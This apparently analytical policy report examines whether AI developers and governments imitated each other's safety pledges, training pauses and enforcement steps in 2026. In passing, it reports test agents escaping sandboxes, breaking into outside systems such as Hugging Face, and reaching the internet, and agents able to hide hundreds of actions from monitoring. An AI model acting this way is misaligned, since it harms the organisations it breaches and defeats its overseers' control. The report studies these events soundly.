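Anthropic's defenders reply that the policy always allowed for revision and included an exception for careless competitors. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, told critics in 2023 that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". He now says he meant only that the policy stated the conditions clearly, not that they would never change. That is a fair reading of the policy, but people understood it differently at the time. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, conceded that the company had misjudged how politics would develop, but argued that the new commitments still carried some weight because outsiders could check more of them.

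Anthropic's reason for retreating affects how much observers should trust other companies' commitments. Anthropic cited competitive pressure, which every developer faces. An observer who believes that explanation should also expect other developers to abandon a promise that would put them far behind, particularly if the observer had thought Anthropic the most committed of them. If Anthropic had found only that its own thresholds were badly written, observers would have no reason to trust OpenAI or Google DeepMind any less. Observers who had read the old exception closely had less reason to change their expectations.

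### What rivals did next

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and hoped that they would copy Anthropic's Risk Reports. The companies' documents don't establish that either happened by the end of spring 2026.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May, three months after Anthropic's retreat, and said it was meant to meet California's law and the European code. OpenAI (2026) said that the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it handles the most serious risks. The April 2025 version of that older framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a model that reaches its highest danger threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. So OpenAI apparently still had a written pause rule after Anthropic had dropped its own.

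Google DeepMind's revisions don't show a copied retreat either. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* added a category called Tracked Capability Levels to the existing Critical Capability Levels. It also links to Anthropic's compliance document for the Californian law, which version 3.0 did not include among its links to other companies' policies. This shows that Google DeepMind was following what Anthropic published, but the law gave it a reason to do so regardless of what it thought of the abandoned pledge.

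The law may also explain why Anthropic and OpenAI now each have one document for regulators and another for their own policy. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework, according to Stelling and colleagues. This gives companies a reason to keep their more ambitious promises out of the document for regulators. The two companies could therefore have made the same choice without either copying the other.

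Anthropic kept revising its policy. In April, after readers found the wording unclear, Anthropic (2026) added a statement that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. These changes made the policy clearer and its oversight somewhat stronger but did not restore the duty to pause.

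A few months is a short time to look for imitation, and some forms of it would be hard to see. OpenAI's framework already had its clause about careless rivals, so the company could lower its safeguards without rewriting the framework, although it would have to announce the change. If another company had planned to promise a pause but quietly dropped the idea after February, there would be no published record of it.

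## Did rivals follow when AI laboratories slowed down in 2026?

Between April and December 2026, several leading AI companies withheld finished models from customers or stopped training new ones. These were larger sacrifices than rewriting a safety framework, which requires a developer to give up little, and rivals could see at least some of them. Those months are the best opportunity so far to observe how AI developers respond to a competitor's sacrifice.

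The companies also shared a reason for caution. Over the summer, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into the systems of outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

The table lists the main sacrifices and what a rival did next, whether or not the first act caused the second.

| Date | Who acted | What it gave up | What a rival did next | Gap | Did the rival keep to it? |
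|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | General release of Claude Mythos Preview | OpenAI and Google restricted access to new models in September | About five months | Partly: OpenAI widened access but withheld the strongest hacking functions |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Two weeks of some training | Anthropic disclosed a pause of its own | 13 days | Yes, by its own account, for several weeks |
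| 31 August | Anthropic | Some outside tests and riskier training environments | None reported | – | – |
| 12 September | Anthropic | Some secrecy, by promising to admit embedded evaluators | OpenAI promised the same | Same day | Partly, after 65 days |
| By 15 September | Meta | An earlier launch for a Muse model | None reported | – | – |
| 20 September | OpenAI | 11 days of training its most capable models | Anthropic disclosed a delay to its next model | Five weeks | The delay was due to last until January |
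| 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | None reported | – | – |
| 30 November | Anthropic | At least six weeks before training its next model | OpenAI called for limits on AI but announced no new pause | Same day | Nothing to keep yet |

### Keeping a model from customers

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but judged it too dangerous to release to the general public. Amodei later wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches, a software blog critical of Anthropic, quoted the remark.

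OpenAI and Google restricted models of their own in September. OpenAI let only a small group of testers use the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Google limited early access to its new model, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026).

OpenAI had its own reason to restrict Astra. It was the company's first model to reach the highest danger level for cybersecurity in a framework that OpenAI had adopted a year before Anthropic announced Mythos. Anthropic may still have made restricted launches easier to defend to customers and shareholders.

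A company that restricts a model's release loses sales, but its research needn't slow down. Its staff can still use the model, including to build the next one. A rival that sees no product on sale could therefore think the company has slowed down when it is moving quickly in private.

### Pauses in training

OpenAI was the first to announce a training pause. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running software safely. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

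On 31 August Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The disclosure came 13 days after OpenAI announced its own pause, but this is weak evidence of imitation. Anthropic's pause could have begun before OpenAI's announcement, and both companies had just discovered their agents in other people's systems, which could have led each to pause independently.

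Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these changes were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. He also thought the companies still lacked serious controls to prevent such incidents, which the extra time was supposed to help them build.

OpenAI paused training again on 20 September after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found new software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and get online, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws, blocked internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

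OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume training. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found in a pilot review that agents could have hidden hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this by late October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

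Anthropic released two models during those 11 days, Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September. No company can plan, train and launch a model that quickly, so the releases don't show that Anthropic was exploiting OpenAI's pause. Finding out whether rivals exploit a pause would require tracking their spending and training plans over the following months, and companies keep most of that information secret.

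Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Meta's delay of Muse AI shows that a company can slow down without agreeing that others should. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited the delay while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

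### The embedded-evaluator pledge

The clearest case of one company following another in 2026 concerned evaluators' access rather than the pace of development. On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, whether or not anyone else did. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported the same day that Altman would match the commitment. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*, Altman called evaluators with "employee-like access" a great idea and wrote that "we will do the same".

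Altman was under other pressure too. Safety researchers had recently resigned from both companies, accusing the industry of racing towards superintelligence without enough control, according to *Altman e Musk endossam fala de CEO da Anthropic sobre riscos* (2026). Altman also ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026, partly because of unfinished safety work. But the speed of his reply and his reference to doing "the same" leave little doubt that he was responding to Amodei.

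#### What OpenAI delivered

On 16 November, 65 days later, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms. (Zvi Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi, who had criticised Anthropic for dropping its pause pledge.)

Apollo planned to put six people inside OpenAI for four months, mainly to find out whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect it. METR would look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it works, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like ordinary contract work.

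The assessors can use unreleased models, source code and training data and talk to staff, but only as each assessment requires. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

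Suppose an engineer tells Apollo over lunch that a test was rushed. If OpenAI will not confirm this and Apollo cannot find other proof, Apollo has to leave it out. Apollo can still say that OpenAI declined to confirm something, without revealing what it was, and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI chose good assessors and nobody forced it to admit them. But he argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-like access Altman promised. OpenAI presented them as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government, and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that the company is retreating from the pledge, though he hopes he is wrong. The Accord also makes Anthropic's influence harder to judge, because by November it had given OpenAI another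 reason to admit assessors.

#### What Anthropic delivered

Anthropic says its own evaluators have started work. In his response to Amodei's November essay, however, Mowshowitz doubts that either company has provided the full access it promised. He thinks even a well-meaning company finds such access expensive and inconvenient because it has intellectual property to protect.

METR's long review of Anthropic in the autumn doesn't settle the matter, because Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that this work began well before the pledge and was separate from it (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

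OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise within hours and delivered a smaller version of it two months later. If Mowshowitz is right about both companies, OpenAI has not done much worse than Anthropic. To compare the two properly, outsiders would need to see the terms of Anthropic's agreements in similar detail to OpenAI's.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

The delay Amodei announced on 30 November applies to pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from data. Anthropic moved the start of this stage for its next model from November to January. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei's reasons, which were to protect the company's model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) from theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its goals match what people intend.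 Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision.

He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic is continuing smaller experiments, which will make up for part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January.

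Anthropic has made other changes that would be harder to reverse quickly. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, mostly from teams that train and run its models. At least 100 employees, including senior technical leaders, are now joining them. Anthropic has also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

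#### A wait before the next model

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. Lotz reported that Amodei describes this as an experiment and a first step towards a speed limit on AI that builds better AI. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The rule slows research less than a complete two-week stop would, because staff can still use the previous model. Suppose a new model would let them work twice as fast. During the 14-day wait, they would do what would take seven days with the new model, so they would lose seven days of work. If Anthropic trained such a model every two months, it would lose about one week in every nine.

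Anthropic could lose less, because the rule exempts work on alignment, security and safety. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides which projects count as safety work, and that the essay names nobody to check that the company observes the 14 days. An evaluator could examine a log of which projects used the new model, but Anthropic has not said it will publish one.

#### OpenAI's reply

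OpenAI responded a few hours later with *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and Brockman. It argues that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing successive levels of capability. The piece announces no new pause, but says the one in September came "at a real competitive cost". It also complains that OpenAI has to make such decisions without knowing whether other companies apply comparable standards.

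Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the statement doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

The week before, on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published years of internal data on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. He proposed perplexity as a common measure of AI progress (IBTimes Australia, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*, 2026). Publishing the data was a small sacrifice for OpenAI, because competitors could learn something from it. Amodei welcomed the measure in his essay, so by then the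 two companies were responding to each other publicly.

Anthropic may also have found it easier to slow down because OpenAI already had, though Amodei doesn't give this as a reason. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, observed that safety problems had delayed OpenAI by about as much that autumn. He thought a company in Anthropic's position should want to move no more slowly than everyone else. On that view, Anthropic's delay was more a way of matching time its rivals had already lost than a gamble that they would follow.

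#### Google, Meta and xAI

Google did not visibly slow down. The day before Amodei's essay, news emerged that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, had told the Financial Times that being at the frontier was "priority zero". Mathur (2026) adds in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* that Google had recently released four versions of its Gemini 4 model. The latest, Neon, came out on 18 November, according to unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026).

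These models are weak evidence of how Google responded to Anthropic's delay. Kavukcuoglu attributed much of the improvement to investments and decisions made six or seven months earlier, according to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*. Google had also been behind, and in August the research firm SemiAnalysis had stopped counting it among the leading laboratories. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, a company that is behind should race until it catches up, even if everyone is cooperating. Google's behaviour in 2027 would therefore be more informative if it has caught up by then.

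Google's position is also hard to read because its leadership changed. Demis Hassabis endorsed Amodei's first essay in September, but he had handed the running of DeepMind to Kavukcuoglu in August and become its chairman. His support may therefore have been a poor guide for rivals trying to predict what Google would do.

No reports up to 3 December describe a matching delay by Google, Meta or xAI. Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX, wrote "Dario is right" in September but gave no details of what he would do. Three days is far too short to conclude that none of them will follow, though it is long enough for an endorsement, as Altman showed in September.

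### Can outsiders verify the delay?

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining starts. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one group of models and be using its computers for later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway.

METR's findings are compatible with that suspicion, since Anthropic finished training an unreleased model in September or October. They are equally compatible with Amodei's account that the next model would have followed in November. Another commenter thought an employee would probably expose a fake pause. That risk would give Anthropic a reason to be honest, but only if enough employees knew the original plan.

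Better evidence comes from the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public. According to Tech Trenches, the prospectus said Anthropic had "recently" decided to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. Anthropic listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

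Lying in a prospectus is legally risky for a company, which is why even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic postponed something. In Fearon's terms, the filing tied Anthropic's hands more firmly than an essay could. But it doesn't verify the dates or how much work Anthropic gave up, or show whether the company needed the extra weeks for another reason.

Any rival that read the filing knew about the delay five weeks before the essay, so OpenAI may have had more than a few hours to decide on its reply. Pachocki made his proposal four weeks after the filing, but there is no sign that the filing prompted him. He gave a different reason, that AI might transform its own training methods as soon as 2027.

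Investors don't seem to have considered the delay very costly. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, eleven days after they began trading. Tech Trenches admits that this is weak evidence, because index funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason. Shareholders could also have read about the delay before they bought.

### Recruits, customers and journalists

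Amodei's "Race to the Top" would explain why a company might follow even if nobody forces it to. He expects rivals to adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and the public to oversee companies better if it knows more about the risks. He also relies on pressure from recruits who tell other companies why they chose Anthropic, and sometimes from customers and journalists.

Amodei compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand, because it needs no agreement between companies and people may not notice it. This also makes it hard to check. He writes of "practice X" without naming an example, the companies that adopted it or how long they took. Records of why candidates declined offers, and of what the rejected companies then changed, would be much stronger evidence than his recollection.

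Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates mention a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic. A rival could then overestimate how much researchers care about the practice. The mechanism would still work for a while, since the rival acts on what it believes, but it would stop working if the rival adopted the practice and found that its hiring hadn't improved.

There is some indirect evidence that employees matter. Fortune reported that some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its staff had signed a letter calling for more coordination on the pace of AI. Researchers had also resigned in protest from both OpenAI and Anthropic, so Anthropic's practices did not satisfy everyone who cared about safety.

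The evaluator pledge is the best recent example of a rival matching Anthropic, but recruits can't have caused it in the way Amodei describes. Altman replied on the day the essay was published, before any candidate had time to accept one company's offer and tell another why. He may have anticipated what researchers would think, or been more concerned about the press.

The mechanism should also work better for cheap practices than for expensive ones. Suppose evaluators cost a company $5 million a year, and without them it would have ten fewer researchers, each worth $1 million a year to it. It should then admit evaluators. But it would need to gain far more than ten researchers to make up for delaying its main product by six weeks. This is roughly what happened in 2026. OpenAI quickly promised to admit evaluators, but no rival had matched the six-week delay by early December.

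### Twice as fast

Anthropic was speeding up its work while Amodei was asking the industry to slow down. METR's review of the company, published on 5 November, covered about 11 weeks from mid-August to late October. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

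The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and thought most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. Staff with access to the strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported from Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers these staff reports very hard to interpret, according to Tech Trenches.

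The benchmark result is also limited to tasks that a computer can mark automatically, and messier work may not have accelerated as much. Chan and Huamani write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that Anthropic may also have underestimated its earlier progress, which would make the recent figures look more impressive.

Anthropic removed a good deal of METR's evidence before publication. McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That concern is reasonable, since a rival could copy what it learned. But removing the evidence also makes it harder for a rival to tell whether Anthropic has really slowed down, which it would need to know before slowing down too.

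If Anthropic develops its models at 1.9 times the old rate but stops completely for six weeks in a year, it still progresses about 1.7 times as fast over that year as it used to. The actual delay probably slows it less than a complete stop would, since its smaller experiments are continuing. This doesn't show that Anthropic broke a promise, because METR's data end in October, before the delay began, and Amodei's September essay called for the industry to slow down together.

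The same acceleration makes the delay a bigger competitive sacrifice. Six weeks at the new rate produce more progress than 11 weeks at the old one, so a company that stops loses more ground to a rival that keeps going.

The leading companies also kept releasing products. Besides its two September models, Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 on 7 October and new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. OpenAI began introducing GPT-6 to paying ChatGPT users in October. These releases are weaker evidence against a slowdown than METR's report, because they show only that the companies were still willing to sell what they had built. A company could stop training and still have models to sell for months.

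Public releases can also make development look slower than it is. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could have argued that its pace had barely changed, apart from a jump with Mythos. The acceleration became clear only when METR included unreleased models. A rival that can't see those models may not notice that Anthropic has sped up or slowed down until months later, after it has made its own plans.

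## Does a government's firmness or retreat on AI change what developers and other governments do?

Two governments moved in almost opposite directions in 2026, while developers were pausing and restarting their training runs. In August, the European Union gained the power to fine companies that broke its rules on advanced AI. In September, US President Donald Trump settled for the companies' promise to police themselves. The leading developers sell in both places, so researchers cannot compare developers that faced only the firmer government with developers that faced only the more lenient one. Most of the evidence about cause comes from the timing of events and the reasons companies and officials gave.

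### Europe's powers and its postponement

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents, since August 2025. For the first year, the European Commission could not fine violators. Its AI Office began enforcing the duties on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The office can demand technical documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as biological attacks, hacking and loss of control.

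The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. If it put the chance of that fine at 10%, the expected cost would be €60 million, or about one day's turnover. The Commission's power to take models off the market could worry the company more. If a quarter of its sales were in Europe, withdrawing all its models there for three months would cost it €1.25 billion in sales.

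The EU retreated on another part of the Act six days before these powers began. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July and postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts.

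The postponement gives frontier developers little direct reason to relax, because it does not change the duties on general-purpose models. It is also weak evidence about the EU's resolve, though it could still have lowered developers' opinion of it. The EU said that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up authorities, and even a tough regulator might have waited for those. The Omnibus also added a ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent. There is no sign that a frontier developer weakened a safety commitment because of the postponement.

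### Signing up before anyone could be fined

Developers had to decide how far to cooperate a year before the European Commission could punish them. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice on transparency, copyright and safety, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025).

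Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Those benefits matter only to a company that thinks scrutiny and fines are likely. The signatures therefore suggest that most leading developers took the Commission's threat seriously before the Commission could carry it out. Meta's refusal on 18 July did not lead to wider refusals. Two weeks later, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all on the Commission's first list of signatories.

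Signing the code changed what these companies said, but the Act's duties bound them whether they signed or not. OpenAI went slightly further in May 2026 by writing its Frontier Governance Framework partly to meet the code. That is a real response to regulation, but the document doesn't show that OpenAI tested or secured its models differently.

A better test of conduct is the Act's requirement that developers publish a summary of the material they used to train their models. The requirement took effect in August 2025. Complying doesn't require developers to delay a model, though it may invite copyright claims. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) reports that a year later, more than 30 companies had neither published a detailed summary nor joined the AI Office's informal talks on compliance. Without a credible penalty, the duty was not enough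 to make these companies comply. If many of them publish summaries now that the AI Office has written to them, that would be good evidence that enforcement changes conduct even before a fine.

### Questions and warnings

By early December the main public steps had been questions, warnings and one new ban:

| Date in 2026 | What the EU did |
|---|---|
| 24 or 29 August | The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information |
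| 11 September | A Commission spokesman warned that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models |
| 6 November | The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their escaped agents |
| 2 December | The ban on AI-made sexual images took effect, and the Commission questioned Google, Apple and Meta about apps that make them |

Mondaq gives the later August date, and Mätzler gives the earlier one in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, describes the AI Office's approach until then as very cooperative. The leading developers had to explain how they secured their models, used outside evaluators and monitored models already on sale.

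The September warning was much blunter. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control. But the AI Office took until November to send OpenAI and Anthropic its more specific questions, nearly four months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, as saying the Commission had received reports of incidents but still lacked an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some incidents from the press.

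The AI Office's questions carry no penalty, and neither did the notices that had no detectable effect on American paper mills. The questions may work better than those notices because a recall could follow, but the office has not yet publicly ordered one.

Campaigners had urged the Commission to act early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research and advocacy group, expected the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The chain-store models support her view, because a regulator has most to gain from looking tough when most of its cases are still ahead.

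Developers could also judge the Commission by its treatment of other technology companies. In July it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a separate competition law, the Digital Markets Act. Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". A developer might reasonably expect the Commission to accept the same risk to enforce another law, or might equally conclude that it would now avoid a second quarrel.

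#### Did developers behave differently?

Virkkunen says that OpenAI and Anthropic reported their incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires, and that companies answered the first requests. The law probably influenced what the companies did, but OpenAI and Anthropic had also disclosed incidents publicly, so they might have told the Commission anyway.

The timing of the training pauses looks coincidental. OpenAI announced its first one on 18 August, at least six days before the AI Office sent any formal request. It announced its second nine days after Regnier's warning, but did so because a model had reached the internet without permission. The day after the warning, Amodei offered to admit embedded evaluators. The Act requires outside testing of the most capable models, so he may have had regulators in mind, but he presented the offer as part of a plan to slow the whole industry.

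The Act may not cover the tests in which the agents escaped. Some lawyers think it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model got out and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. If a court ruled that the Act did not apply even then, other developers would learn that it has a gap, but much less about the AI Office's resolve, because the Office cannot punish what the law allows.

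Enforcement also depends on what the office can find out. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders. The letter's signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to check claims about computing power and test results itself.

### Washington asks companies to police themselves

In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before their release. By the end of September, the White House had apparently gone "in the other direction", as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) puts it. On 29 September he and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* sets out its four commitments:

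- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and watches for unintended hacking.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent auditor or evaluator checks the controls from outside.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees what the internal team and the auditor report.

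Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalties and names no agency to supervise it. A company that didn't intend to pay for safety could sign it as easily as one that intended to keep its commitments. The six companies signed together at the president's invitation, so their signatures don't show that one followed another.

The administration later made the promises easier to check. On 3 December it met the signatories, who agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. If a company misses one of these dates, the others will see whether it faces any consequences.

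So far the Accord has changed what developers say more than what they do. OpenAI counts its agreements with outside assessors towards meeting the Accord, but Altman had promised to admit evaluators before it existed. There is also no good evidence that the government's lighter approach made anyone less careful. OpenAI resumed training two days after signing, but the security fixes it had made during its pause explain that decision more directly.

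### States under federal pressure

The federal government has been firmer with the states than with developers. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The administration then tried to restrain the states without a new law, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. An executive order in December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, proposed a statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict.

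After xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, the state replaced it with a weaker law. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, before any judge had ruled on the suits. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The timing of the change is consistent with the state retreating under legal threat, but doesn't prove that it did, because Colorado's lawmakers may have had their own doubts about the original law.

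Not all other states followed. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad AI law in 2026 although a technology trade group had asked him to veto it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In Utah, State Representative Doug Fiefia withdrew a bill that would have made companies publish safety protocols and report incidents, but he plans to bring it back (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The same federal campaign came before one retreat, one new law and one postponement. States may have judged the threat differently, since EPIC and others argued that a president has no power to cancel state laws.

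#### California and New York

The best evidence of one state influencing another is in the text of their laws. New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, before California's SB 53 became law that September. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York bill in December after lawmakers agreed to changes that brought it much closer to California's.

California's example changed New York's conduct, because New York's legal requirements are different from what they would otherwise have been. The example gave Hochul a law that another governor had already scrutinized and accepted, but also a reason to ask for no more than California had, so it didn't simply make New York firmer. Developers also preferred matching rules, which makes their influence hard to separate from California's.

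#### Congress changes direction

State laws may also be shaping federal legislation. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have overridden some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". In November Trahan proposed that the bill, now called the FRONTIER Act, instead set a minimum standard and leave stricter state laws in place.

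She did so 16 days after Democrats won both houses of Congress. The new majorities probably explain the change better than any state's show of resolve. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Obernolte had not agreed to the new version, and Trump could veto it, so only the proposal has changed so far.

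### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In February 2026 the US government punished Anthropic for refusing to drop limits on the military's use of its model, Claude. Anthropic's Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million, barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use the model for any lawful purpose. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) reports that after Anthropic refused, Trump ordered all federal agencies on 27 February to stop using its products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had historically kept for foreign adversaries, and told military contractors to cut their commercial ties with it.

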